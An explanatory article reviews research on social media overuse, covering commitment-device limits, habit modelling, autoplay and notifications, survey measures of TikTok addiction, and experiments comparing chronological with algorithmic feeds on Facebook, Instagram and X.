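A lock that limits someone's time on Facebook is what economists call a commitment device, a tool people use to restrict their own future choices. Someone who expects to use Facebook for exactly as long as they want has no use for the lock, and it might shut them out when they need to answer a message. People who choose the lock and give up money to keep it presumably expect that they will later want to use Facebook more than they now think is good for them.

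About 89% of the people who could set limits chose at least one tight enough to have restricted their earlier use. In the last three weeks of the study, from three to six weeks after the final survey, 78% still had such a limit. Average use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, although about 42% wouldn't have given up anything.

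The limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day if people had stuck to them, but many extended their time, and use fell by only 22 minutes. About 12 of those minutes went to other apps on the same phone. People also reported using the six apps for about four more minutes a day on other devices. The payment caused no detectable shift to other phone apps.

The limits had a much larger effect than TikTok's 60-minute reminder for teenagers, which cut use by 1.4%. Participants had chosen their own limits, and most couldn't dismiss them within seconds. But they were adults who had just gone through the settings with guidance from a researcher's survey. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. At the start, only 5% of people surveyed already used an app to limit their phone use, and the researchers excluded them. If a phone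 company added the same feature to a settings menu, probably fewer than 89% of its customers would use it.

People want limits only for the self-control problems they know about. Participants who received neither treatment also underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent average. From this, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people fail to anticipate about a quarter of the temptation they will feel.

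### How a small push grows

To estimate the long-run effect of habit, the researchers use a "habit stock", a running total of past use that partly fades every three weeks. In the simpler version of their model, where people don't plan ahead, the stock changes like this:

next period's s = ρ × (s + x)

A person's use then depends on the stock and on everything else that makes the apps attractive:

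x = (ζs + ξ − p + γ) / (−η)

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| x | Hours a day on the six apps, averaged over a three-week period | 2.55 at the start |
| s | Habit stock left by earlier use | Depends on past use |
| ρ (rho) | Share of the stock and of current use that carries over to the next period | 0.299 |
| ζ (zeta) | How much one unit of stock adds to the appeal of an hour | About $3.08 |
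| ξ (xi) | Appeal of the apps apart from habit and temptation | Differs by person |
| p | Price of an hour | $0, or $2.50 during the payment |
| γ (gamma) | Temptation, the extra appeal people feel in the moment but wouldn't endorse in advance | $1.09 an hour |
| η (eta) | How fast appeal falls as daily use rises | −$2.68 for each extra hour |

Dividing ζ by −η gives 1.15, so each extra minute of habit stock adds 1.15 minutes of daily use.

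Suppose a better feed permanently makes an hour on the apps worth 45 cents more to somebody. Dividing $0.45 by $2.68 gives about 0.17 hours, so this person's use rises by 10 minutes a day in the first three weeks. Of those 10 minutes, 29.9% carry over, which raises the stock by 3.0 minutes and adds 3.4 minutes of use in the next period, for a total rise of 13.4. In the period after that, the extra stock is 0.299 × (3.0 + 13.4) = 4.9 minutes, which adds 5.6 minutes on top of the original 10, for a total rise of 15.6. The table shows this person's use over five three-week periods, alongside the result for a feed that improves only for the first period and then reverts.

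| Extra minutes a day | 1st period | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting improvement | 10 | 13.4 | 15.6 | 17.1 | 18.0 | 19.6 |
| Three-week improvement | 10 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0 |

The second row follows the same path as the effect of the experiment's payment, but upwards instead of downwards. This match doesn't test the model, because the researchers calculated ρ, ζ and η from the three measured effects (56, 19 and 12 minutes).

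On these estimates, when something causes a lasting increase in a person's use, habit roughly doubles that increase, and use then levels off. The Post's light users went from 32 minutes a day on TikTok to 71. For habit to explain that rise in this way, something else would have to add about 20 minutes directly, with habit adding the other 19. Going from 32 minutes to four hours would take a direct increase of about an hour and three quarters, so habit of this strength couldn't turn a light user into a heavy one by itself.

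The model gives everyone the same ρ and ζ, so some individuals could have a much stronger habit than it implies. It also assumes that increases and decreases in use have equal and opposite effects, whereas the experiment tested only a decrease, among people who already spent two and a half hours a day on the apps.

### Is a third of use due to self-control problems?

The study's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. To get this figure, Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits removed all temptation. The limits reduced use by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. In the model, this reduction roughly doubles as the habit stock runs down, reaching 48 minutes, or 31% of the original 153.

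But if habit works as it does in the model, the effect of the limits should have grown during the experiment, from 24 minutes to about 33, then 38, then 41. Instead, it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded enough to hide the change in habit, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments.

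The measured effect of the limits is therefore 16%, and the rest of the 31% depends on an amplification that didn't appear when people used the limits. The true share could also be higher than 31%. Many people extended their limits, so the limits probably didn't remove all temptation, and most of the researchers' alternative assumptions gave larger estimates.

Participants also varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper that revisits the experiment, puts the effect of self-control problems at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. People can use an app more than they would like and still value it highly. The paper estimates that overuse costs American social media users about $20 billion a year, while a single large platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a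 year to its American users.

Both treatments lowered participants' scores on a questionnaire about addictive phone use. The payment also raised a combined measure of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people normally differ). Most of that gain came from better concentration, and neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression.

The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and 88% of participants said the pandemic was making them use their phones more. Short videos have also become far more popular since then. For both reasons, the habit and the temptation could be stronger or weaker today.

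Researchers are now studying how to design a limit that people will keep. People may get annoyed with a limit they can't override and delete it, but one they can override immediately may do little. The three economists, with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer, are comparing the waiting times they randomly assigned in 2020. If temptation passes quickly, a two-minute wait might be enough to let people reconsider, while still letting them open the app when they need it. Allcott and colleagues' 2026 paper also mentions a recent experiment in which a digital wellness course reduced college students' self-reported addictive behaviours.

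### Unpredictable rewards

The experiment shows that using the apps increases later use, but not which features are responsible. The feature critics most often compare with gambling is the unpredictable reward. A slot machine pays out at irregular intervals, and a person swiping through a feed might likewise put up with five dull videos because the sixth could be wonderful.

The most direct evidence on social media and rewards concerns posting. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and three forums, two about fashion and one about gardening. They treated posting like an animal pressing a lever for food in a Skinner box. Animals press faster when food has been arriving at a higher rate, because they miss more food each time they pause. If likes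 work in the same way, people who have been getting more likes should post again sooner.

The researchers fitted two models to the gaps between each person's posts. In one, people adjusted the gaps as they learned how many likes to expect. In the other, each person posted at a steady average rate however many likes they got. The learning model fitted better for about 70% of the Instagram users. This pattern could have other causes, such as a holiday that gives people both better photographs and more time to post them. The researchers therefore ran an online experiment in which they controlled how many likes 176 people received on an imitation social network. It confirmed that likes affected how soon people posted again.

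This supports the idea that people respond to likes as rewards, but it doesn't test the comparison with slot machines. Lindström and colleagues studied whether a higher average rate of likes speeds up posting, whereas the gambling argument is about unpredictability. Testing that argument would require two groups with the same average number of likes, one receiving them steadily and the other in irregular bursts. The study also provides little evidence about people who only watch, since they get no likes.

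Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) followed up this work with 2,696 Twitter users in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*. They compared seven models, including one in which people keep posting at about their recent pace, regardless of likes. A model combining reward learning and habit fitted best. The researchers developed their analysis on 1,138 of the users, published their plan, and then found that a combined model also fitted best among the other 1,558.

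The more often people posted, the more habitual their posting looked. That would fit people posting first for the likes and later out of routine, but the study compares frequent posters with infrequent ones and doesn't show anyone moving from one group to the other. A steady posting rhythm can also have other causes, such as a job that involves posting every morning. Turner and colleagues mention irregular rewards and infinite scroll as features that might strengthen habits, but they didn't test either.

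The argument about unpredictable rewards still relies mostly on analogy when applied to watching videos. Zannettou and colleagues, for example, only suggested the comparison between TikTok's feed and gambling. Brain-imaging studies summarised by Lindström and colleagues show that the brain processes likes much as it does other rewards, such as money. That is a reason to think people enjoy likes, but it doesn't show that likes are addictive, because the brain also responds to food and to praise from a friend.

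### Autoplay and infinite scroll

The end of a book chapter gives the reader a moment to decide whether to carry on. Autoplay shortens that moment between videos by starting the next one automatically, and infinite scroll means a feed never ends. Some lawmakers want to ban both.

Schaffner and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, tested the effect of autoplay on 76 Americans who watched Netflix at least three times a week. Half of them, chosen at random, turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. A browser extension checked the setting, and participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers. Before the study, they watched about 50 minutes a day.

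People without autoplay watched 21 minutes less a day than the comparison group, and their sessions were almost 18 minutes shorter. They took about 24 seconds longer between episodes, but the time between sessions did not clearly change. Viewing rose in both groups, perhaps because being in a study made people think about Netflix, so the 21-minute difference means that viewing rose less without autoplay.

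The effect is large, but the study was small and short. Participants also knew they had changed a setting for a study of their viewing, which may have made them more careful. To judge how much viewing normally fluctuates, the team compared the study period with 164 earlier periods of the same length. These periods overlapped heavily, and six months contains only about 16 separate stretches of 11 days, so they provide less information about normal fluctuations than 164 separate periods would.

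Afterwards, about half of the group without autoplay planned to turn it back on, mostly because it was convenient, and about a third planned to leave it off. One participant had started counting episodes because each one now meant reaching for the remote. Allcott and colleagues (2026) call a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it but use it in the moment, and merely engaging if they would be happy to have it. By that definition, autoplay may be addictive for some viewers and merely engaging for others.

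In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American YouTube users. Respondents named autoplay and recommendations as the main features that made them feel less in control, and said search and playlists made them feel more in control. The survey didn't measure whether any of these features made people watch for longer.

The Netflix result may not apply to TikTok. Netflix plays another episode if the viewer does nothing, whereas TikTok viewers swipe, making a small decision every few seconds. Autoplay also lengthened Netflix sessions without detectably bringing people back sooner, while the Post's light users increased their TikTok viewing almost entirely by opening the app more often. The same effect on TikTok could help explain why people stay too long on a given evening, but not most of that growth.

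In 2024 Schaffner and colleagues listed infinite scroll among the features whose influence researchers still needed to measure. Two studies from 2026 examine ways to interrupt it. *Can't Stop* examines how context and personal traits affect how well gradual interventions work on short-video apps. *Seeing Your Mindless Face* examines whether seeing a live image of oneself interrupts mindless scrolling. In that experiment, 84 people watched YouTube Shorts for as long as they liked, up to half an hour, in a laboratory furnished with cushions and blankets.

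An interruption that reduces scrolling doesn't show that the endless feed caused it, because the interruption could work whatever the cause. To measure the effect of infinite scroll, researchers would have to give some people a feed that stops, say after 50 videos, with a button to load more. The trial would also have to last for months to show whether light users with the endless feed became heavier users.

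### Notifications

Notifications could help build a habit by acting as cues. Someone who opens Instagram every time the phone buzzes may eventually do so without thinking, and may start to reach for the phone even when it hasn't buzzed. Because notifications arrive between sessions, they are more likely than autoplay to cause extra visits.

The platform experiments that Sigerson and colleagues collected only partly support this account. Pinterest's badges clearly brought people back, but the effect shrank over time. It should have grown if each response had strengthened a habit. People may have learned to ignore the badges. Facebook's users eventually spent more time on the platform after the company limited notifications to relevant ones. Irrelevant notifications may weaken the habit because they annoy people or because people learn not to look.

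These tests also can't separate a cue's effect from that of the information it carries. A person who opens the app to read a message from her sister is responding to the message, and she might have read it just as quickly by email. A badge that appears when there is nothing new would test cueing better, but a company that tried it would be deceiving its users.

Other cues come from outside the app. Over 70% of participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up. For them, waking up may be the cue, and turning off notifications wouldn't remove it.

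## Heavy use compared with addiction: a survey matched to watch histories

A behavioural addiction is a compulsion to repeat an activity even though it causes significant distress or damages the person's life. Hours of use aren't part of that definition, so researchers who want to know whether heavy users are addicted have to ask them about harm and loss of control. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Cai Yang and four colleagues asked 1,590 TikTok users such questions, then compared the answers of 107 of them with their watch histories.

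### Six statements and a direct question

The team recruited regular TikTok users in the United States and Europe through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They adapted the Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale, a Norwegian questionnaire. Its designers gave 423 students 18 statements, three for each of six signs of addiction, and for each sign kept the statement that fitted best with the rest of the scale (*Development of a Facebook Addiction Scale*, 2012).

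People rate each statement from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often"). Yang and colleagues counted a rating of 3 ("sometimes") or higher as a sign of addiction, and classed anyone with at least four of the six signs as "highly likely addicted". They also included anyone who agreed with the statement "I consider myself addicted to TikTok".

This put 27% of participants in the group, and 39% of those aged 18 to 24. The scale alone would have put 23% there. The other 78 people qualified only through the direct question.

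| Sign | What the statement describes | Share of the "highly likely addicted" rating it 3 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Mood modification | Using TikTok to forget personal problems | 97% |
| Tolerance | Feeling an urge to use it more and more | 92% |
| Salience | Often thinking about it or planning to use it | 85% |
| Relapse | Trying to cut down and failing | 69% |
| Conflict | Using it so much that work or studies suffer | 41% |
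| Withdrawal | Feeling restless or troubled without it | 33% |

Although the researchers define addiction by harm, most of the group didn't report harm to their work or studies even "sometimes". When the researchers changed everyone's answer on this to "very rarely", 35 of the 39 group members who had donated their histories still qualified. Some may have lost sleep or quarrelled with their families, which the scale doesn't cover. But a person can also qualify without any harm, by sometimes looking forward to TikTok, wanting more of it, watching it to forget a bad day and failing to cut down. The 27% is closer to a count of people with several warning signs than of people with an addiction.

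### More visits, not longer ones

The researchers accepted only watch histories that covered at least 90 days and treated a gap of more than about three minutes between videos as the end of a session.

| | Less likely addicted (35 people) | Moderately likely (33) | Highly likely (39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | 50 minutes | 62 minutes | 87 minutes |
| Average session | 8.1 minutes | 7.9 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
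| Average gap between sessions | about 9 hours | 4 to 5 hours | 4 to 5 hours |
| Share of viewing between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. | 51% | 50% | 44% |

Dividing viewing time by session length gives roughly ten sessions a day for users highly likely to be addicted and six for those less likely to be. Extra visits also account for most of the growth in use among light users in the Post's data. A recommender that brings people back sooner would therefore make their records look more like those of users highly likely to be addicted, whether or not it harmed them.

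All three groups finished about 30% of the videos and liked, shared or saved 8% or 9% of them.

Age and sex could explain some of the difference in viewing time. Of the 39 highly likely addicted donors, 17 were under 25 and 24 were women. Of the 35 less likely addicted donors, 7 were under 25 and 12 were women. The highly likely addicted donors weren't especially heavy users by the standards of the Post, whose heavy users watched for about four hours a day.

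### Why hours identify addiction poorly

Yang and colleagues then trained a small neural network to pick out the highly likely addicted from four measures: viewing time, videos per session, the gap between sessions, and how many of the videos had cheerful descriptions. They judged it by its F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the people the model flags who really belong to the group. Recall is the share of the group that the model finds. The formula is:

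F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The network had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.46, which gives an F1 of 0.55 out of a possible 1. The table shows the numbers of people these proportions imply, along with the result of flagging everyone.

| Method | People flagged | Correctly flagged | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time only | 28 | 16 | 23 | 0.48 |
| All four measures | 27 | 18 | 21 | 0.55 |
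| Four measures plus survey answers about use | 35 | 25 | 14 | 0.68 |
| Flagging everybody | 107 | 39 | 0 | 0.53 |

Measured by F1, the network barely beat flagging everybody, and viewing time alone did worse. F1 understates the network's performance a little because it doesn't count the 59 people the network correctly did not flag. Still, the network missed more than half of the group. It improved when the researchers added people's own accounts of their use, including how often they checked TikTok in the first half hour after waking.

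Viewing time is a poor guide to addiction, as two hypothetical students illustrate. Maya and Leo each watch TikTok for 90 minutes a day. Maya watches on the bus and while her dinner cooks, and before exams she deletes the app for a fortnight without missing it. Leo watches when he should be writing his dissertation. He has missed two deadlines, and has deleted the app four times and reinstalled it each time within a day. Any cut-off based on hours would classify them the same way. Time of day might help distinguish them if Leo watches at 3 a.m., but a nurse on a night-shift break might also watch then.

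Donors' watch time didn't always match their addiction group. At least 11 of the 39 donors in the "highly likely addicted" group watched for less than about 50 minutes a day, which was the average for the "less likely addicted" group. In that second group, at least six watched for more than 87 minutes a day, the average for the first. TikTok could probably build a better model, but its logs wouldn't include consequences such as Leo's missed deadlines.

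### How the cut-off changes the number of addicts

The label the network was meant to predict also depends heavily on the scoring rule. The University of Bergen's *New Research about Facebook Addiction* gives a stricter rule than Yang and colleagues used, requiring answers of "often" or "very often" on at least four statements. In *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes*, Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk (2022) applied four rules to the same answers from 573 British and 474 American adults.

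| Rule | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| "Often" or higher on all six | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| "Often" or higher on at least four | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| "Sometimes" or higher on all six | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| "Sometimes" or higher on at least four | 15.0% | 11.0% |

Cheng and colleagues prefer the last and most lenient rule because it agreed best with the groups that a statistical program found from the answers alone. That agreement doesn't show how many of these people a clinician would diagnose. Cheng and colleagues also found that withdrawal, conflict and mood modification had the strongest links with probable depression and anxiety. Withdrawal and conflict were the two signs that Yang's highly likely addicted group reported least.

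Estimates from around the world have the same problem. *Prevalence of social media addiction across 32 nations* (2021) combined 63 samples and found a prevalence of 5%, 13% or 25%, depending on how strict the studies' rules were. Another approach is to add up the six ratings. *Risk Factors Associated With Social Media Addiction* uses a cut-off of 24 out of 30, which it describes as the best match with clinical diagnosis. A person with four ratings of "sometimes" and two of "very rarely" would score only 14 but count as highly likely to be addicted under Yang and colleagues' rule.

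Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020), in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, made fun of lenient rules for classing people as addicted by rewriting social media addiction scales to ask about spending time with friends. They classed 69% of 807 people as addicted to their friends. Their rule was even more lenient than the usual one, because answering "neither agree nor disagree" counted towards addiction. But the study shows how easily such scales can count enjoying something, and wanting more of it, as a symptom.

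### Do people overestimate their own addiction?

The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argue that most people who feel addicted to Instagram aren't. They surveyed 380 American users with an average age of 44. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction. Anderson told Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that the share who are actually addicted is probably even lower, because a professional wouldn't diagnose everyone at risk.

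In Yang's survey, almost the same share of people, 17%, called themselves addicted. The symptom scores differed much more, placing 23% of the TikTok users in the top group but only 2% of the Instagram users at risk. TikTok may be harder to stop using, and Yang's participants were younger, with more than 60% under 35. But both teams used versions of the Bergen scale, and in Cheng's study the choice of classification rule alone changed the British figure more than twentyfold. Whether people overestimate their addiction therefore depends heavily on the threshold researchers choose.

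Anderson and Wood also claim that the word "addiction" harms people by making them feel less in control. In the survey, people who called themselves addicted reported less control and more failed attempts to cut back, but the failed attempts may be why they chose the word. So the researchers ran an experiment with 824 daily Instagram users, described in Nautilus' *You're Probably Not Addicted to Social Media* (2025). They told a randomly chosen half that their use might be addictive, borrowing language from a US Surgeon General's warning, and had them reflect on this before answering questions about control and blame. The other half answered the questions first. Those who read about addiction before answering felt less in control, blamed themselves more and had a stronger desire to cut down.

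Random assignment makes it likely that the exercise caused these differences, but it's less clear that the word "addiction" did. The comparison group hadn't yet reflected on their use, so ten minutes of thinking about a "bad habit" might have had the same effect. A third group with a prompt about habit would have tested this. People also answered straight after reading an official-sounding warning, and the feeling may have worn off by the evening. The feeling may also have been accurate, since participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment underestimated how much they would use their phones. A stronger desire to cut down could help some people, if it lasts.

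Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media spread the idea. They counted 4,383 American articles over three years that used the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 that used "social media habit". The counts show which phrase journalists prefer, but not that the phrase makes readers feel addicted.

### The dispute over a diagnosis

Social media addiction is not a recognised disorder in either of the main diagnostic manuals, according to *Social Media Use in Youth* (Velez, Rached and colleagues, 2026), a resource document for the American Psychiatric Association. The association's DSM-5 classifies gambling as a behavioural addiction and lists internet gaming as a condition that needs more research. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes both gambling and gaming disorders. Marc Potenza, an addiction psychiatrist at Yale, told Psychiatric Times (2026) that doctors might be able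 to diagnose problematic social media use under an ICD-11 category for "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviors". Despite the lack of a specific diagnosis, a California court held Google and Meta liable for $6 million over addictive social media use, according to *Academic expert* (2026).

Supporters of the term want a diagnosis because some people are seriously ill and clinicians have no agreed way to identify them. Esther Rincón, a psychologist at San Pablo CEU University, told Science Media Centre Spain (*Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature*, 2025) that she and her colleagues see "very serious cases", including children who are failing at school. Patients rarely come in saying they are addicted to Instagram, and the problem usually emerges alongside another one, such as depression. In Live Science's *Should compulsive shopping and gaming be considered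 an addiction?*, the psychiatrist Nathan Carroll argues that people often can't see their own addiction, so clear criteria would help them recognise it and get treatment.

Sceptics worry that a diagnosis would treat ordinary enthusiasm as an illness. *Beyond time spent online* notes that researchers were already discussing "TV addiction" in 1991, and that critics still see no clear line between being absorbed in something and being addicted to it. Anderson and Wood prefer "habit" partly because it suggests easier remedies, such as turning off notifications or keeping the phone in another room. Calling heavy use a habit doesn't excuse the companies, because apps, according to Anderson, a former social media consultant, are "intentionally designed to create strong habits".

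But those remedies may not be enough for Leo, who has already deleted the app four times. "Habit" also leaves out the harm.

"Problematic use" is a milder term than "addiction", but the two are defined in similar ways. Velez and colleagues define problematic use by impaired control, preoccupation, tolerance, withdrawal and significant interference with a person's life, which is close to the Bergen scale's list. *Loneliness and Problematic Social Media Use Among Adolescents* uses the Bergen scale itself, and chooses the milder name to avoid implying a diagnosis. Changing the name doesn't settle where the cut-off should be. The term can also cover much more than social media. MTV Lebanon's *مشكلة صحيّة عالميّة تستدعي تدخّلًا عاجلًا!* reports a November 2026 estimate in *The Lancet Psychiatry* that problematic internet use may affect more than one in ten people worldwide. According to The Irish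 Times' *Problematic internet use should be treated as a global health concern* (2026), the behaviours involved include online shopping and pornography use.

The two sides disagree more about how much evidence a diagnosis needs than about whether social media addiction exists. Mark Griffiths of Nottingham Trent University, whose six criteria are the basis of the Bergen scale, believes some people are addicted to social media, but he requires that they meet all six. At most a third of the people Yang classed as highly likely to be addicted could do so, because only a third reported withdrawal. Griffiths told Live Science that most of the research is of "relatively low quality", and that a diagnosis would need better population studies, biological research and proof that treatment works. Carroll puts more weight on whether the behaviour disrupts several parts of a person's life, and thinks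 there is already "some good evidence" for social media addiction.

Anderson and Wood's position depends on symptoms being rare, so a high rate of withdrawal and conflict among younger users would count against it. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, recommends repeating their study with people aged 12 to 30. Clinicians could also interview a random sample of users without seeing their questionnaire scores or watch histories. The interviews would show how many of the users the Bergen scale flags are impaired, and which cut-off score, if any, identifies impaired users.

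## Personalised and chronological feeds compared on Facebook, Instagram and X

Researchers have compared the ranking algorithms on Facebook, Instagram and X with a chronological feed to measure how much the algorithms themselves raise use. A chronological feed puts the newest posts first and makes no predictions about users. People generally used the services more with the algorithm, though the size of the effect varied a lot.

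### Three months without the algorithm

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran their experiment with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US presidential election. Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that they recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds. They then randomly assigned participants to keep the usual feed or get a chronological one from 24 September to 23 December.

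People with the chronological feed spent "dramatically less time" on both apps, and they liked, shared and commented less. They spent some of that time on competitors' engagement-optimised feeds instead. Over the whole study, their use rose by 2.19 hours on TikTok (36%) and 5.63 hours on YouTube (20%), or about a minute and a half and four minutes a day. Their total screen time therefore fell by less than their time on Meta's apps did.

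Unlike Kuaishou's test of RLUR, the Meta experiment comes close to measuring the effect of having an engagement-optimised feed at all. It is less informative about light users. In a parallel experiment that removed reshared posts, volunteers with the normal feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American who used it at least monthly. Volunteers without reshares spent 64% more than that average, or about 5% less than those with the normal feed. Guess and colleagues recruited in a similar way, so their volunteers were probably keen users too. However, they weighted their results by how many days people were active, among other things.

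The chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, the increase happened because Meta's algorithm lowers the ranking of sources that repeatedly share misinformation. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the feed to 48.1%, and posts from politically opposed sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%.

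The chronological feed had no detectable effect on affective polarisation, which means hostility towards the opposing party, although the researchers had expected a reduction. It also had no clear effect on opinions about issues, knowledge of the news or turnout. The experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations, so any average effect on it was probably very small.

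Three months may be too short to change opinions people have held for years. The algorithm also still affected the chronological group, because their friends had ranked feeds and passed on posts they had found there.

### The emergency measures

While Guess and colleagues were running their experiment, Meta introduced 63 "break-glass" measures, temporary changes to the ranked feed meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues didn't report these measures. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argue that the experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that restricted misinformation more than usual.

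They used a separate Meta dataset to track which news Facebook users saw. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than at other times. The table shows how much this difference could matter, starting from Guess and colleagues' result that the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

| Assumption | Untrustworthy posts in ranked feed, per 100 in chronological feed | Gap |
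|---|---|---|
| As measured | 59 | 41 |
| Without a 24% cut on 51 of the 91 days | 68 | 32 |
| Without a 24% cut on all 91 days | 78 | 22 |

The 51 days run from 3 November to the end of the experiment. On these rough figures, the emergency measures explain between a fifth and a half of the gap. However, the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and Meta hasn't published the exact timing of most of the changes. A surge in false election stories could also have hidden part of the measures' effect.

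The criticism is mostly about what people saw, but it could also affect the result on time spent. Bagchi and colleagues note that some Facebook employees claim the company dropped the safeguards for the sake of growth. If the safeguards made the ranked feed less engaging, Facebook's normal algorithm keeps people on the platform even longer than the experiment suggests.

Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor whom the project appointed as its observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the academics' independence. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company can change its algorithm to look better if it knows when a study is running, but they don't show that Meta did this.

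### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) did not depend on the company because it used a setting that X already offered. In 2023, users could choose between a "For you" feed, which the algorithm ranked, and a "Following" feed, which showed posts in chronological order from accounts they followed. The researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned setting for about seven weeks that summer. The main results cover 4,965 people.

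Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The team could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had not been using it and off for people who had. In each case, the comparison group kept its old setting.

| Outcome (effects in standard deviations) | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (could be chance) |
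| Preference for conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (could be chance) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (could be chance) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The engagement measure combines people's own answers about their use, so it isn't comparable with the viewing times that Meta recorded. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 82% of the people who switched to the algorithm said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who didn't switch. This means that a smaller share of those who switched reported cutting down, but it doesn't show light users becoming heavy ones. Gauthier and colleagues expect the algorithm to have smaller effects on people who rarely use X.

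Twitter's internal A/B tests also showed that people spent more time on the service with engagement-based ranking than with a chronological feed. However, the "For you" feed both reorders posts and adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. People might stay longer because the best posts come first or because there is more to read, and tests that switch the whole feed can't separate these effects.

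Posts in the algorithmically ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The ranked feed showed news organisations' posts 58% less often and political activists' posts 27% more often. Conservative posts gained more exposure from the ranking than liberal ones did.

After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to describe the Trump investigations as unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The shifts seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

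### Why switching it off did so little

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts it had shown them. They would still see those activists' posts after returning to the chronological feed, unless they unfollowed them.

The researchers checked this by collecting the posts that participants would have seen on the chronological setting. That feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout. This could also help explain why Guess and colleagues detected no change in attitudes. Their participants had used ranked feeds before the experiment, and switching to a chronological one didn't undo their earlier choices about whom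 to follow.

The experiment doesn't fully establish this explanation, though it is plausible. No group switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers couldn't observe whether the new opinions lasted without it. Users who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were also slightly older, more often university-educated and more interested in hard news than the other starting group. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who seek out the chronological setting may also care more about control over their feed, which the team didn't measure.

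A follow-up experiment could settle much of this by taking people who had just spent seven weeks with the algorithmic feed and randomly switching half of them back to the chronological one. If the opinions and follow lists of those switched back both stayed the same, the explanation would be much more plausible. The researchers could also remove the new follows from some of these participants' accounts.

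If an algorithm has helped people find accounts they enjoy, the fall in engagement when it is switched off will also understate how much it contributed to their use. The fall of 0.06 might therefore be smaller than the algorithm's full effect, because people still followed accounts it had helped them find over the years. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed might also have reacted unusually strongly to losing it.

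### Moving only the hostile posts

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, so it's hard to tell which one matters. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, left X's algorithm running and moved only one kind of post. *Science* published the study in 2025.

The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it reached the screen. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. The extension treated a post with at least four of these features as hostile. At the start, about one post in ten met that standard.

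After three days of normal use, the extension either moved hostile posts far down the feed or added extra ones for a week. Each version had its own comparison group. Moving the posts down cut people's exposure to them by 91%.

Participants rated their feelings about the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each difference with roughly three years of the American trend in party hostility. Both estimates are imprecise. The true warming, for example, could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

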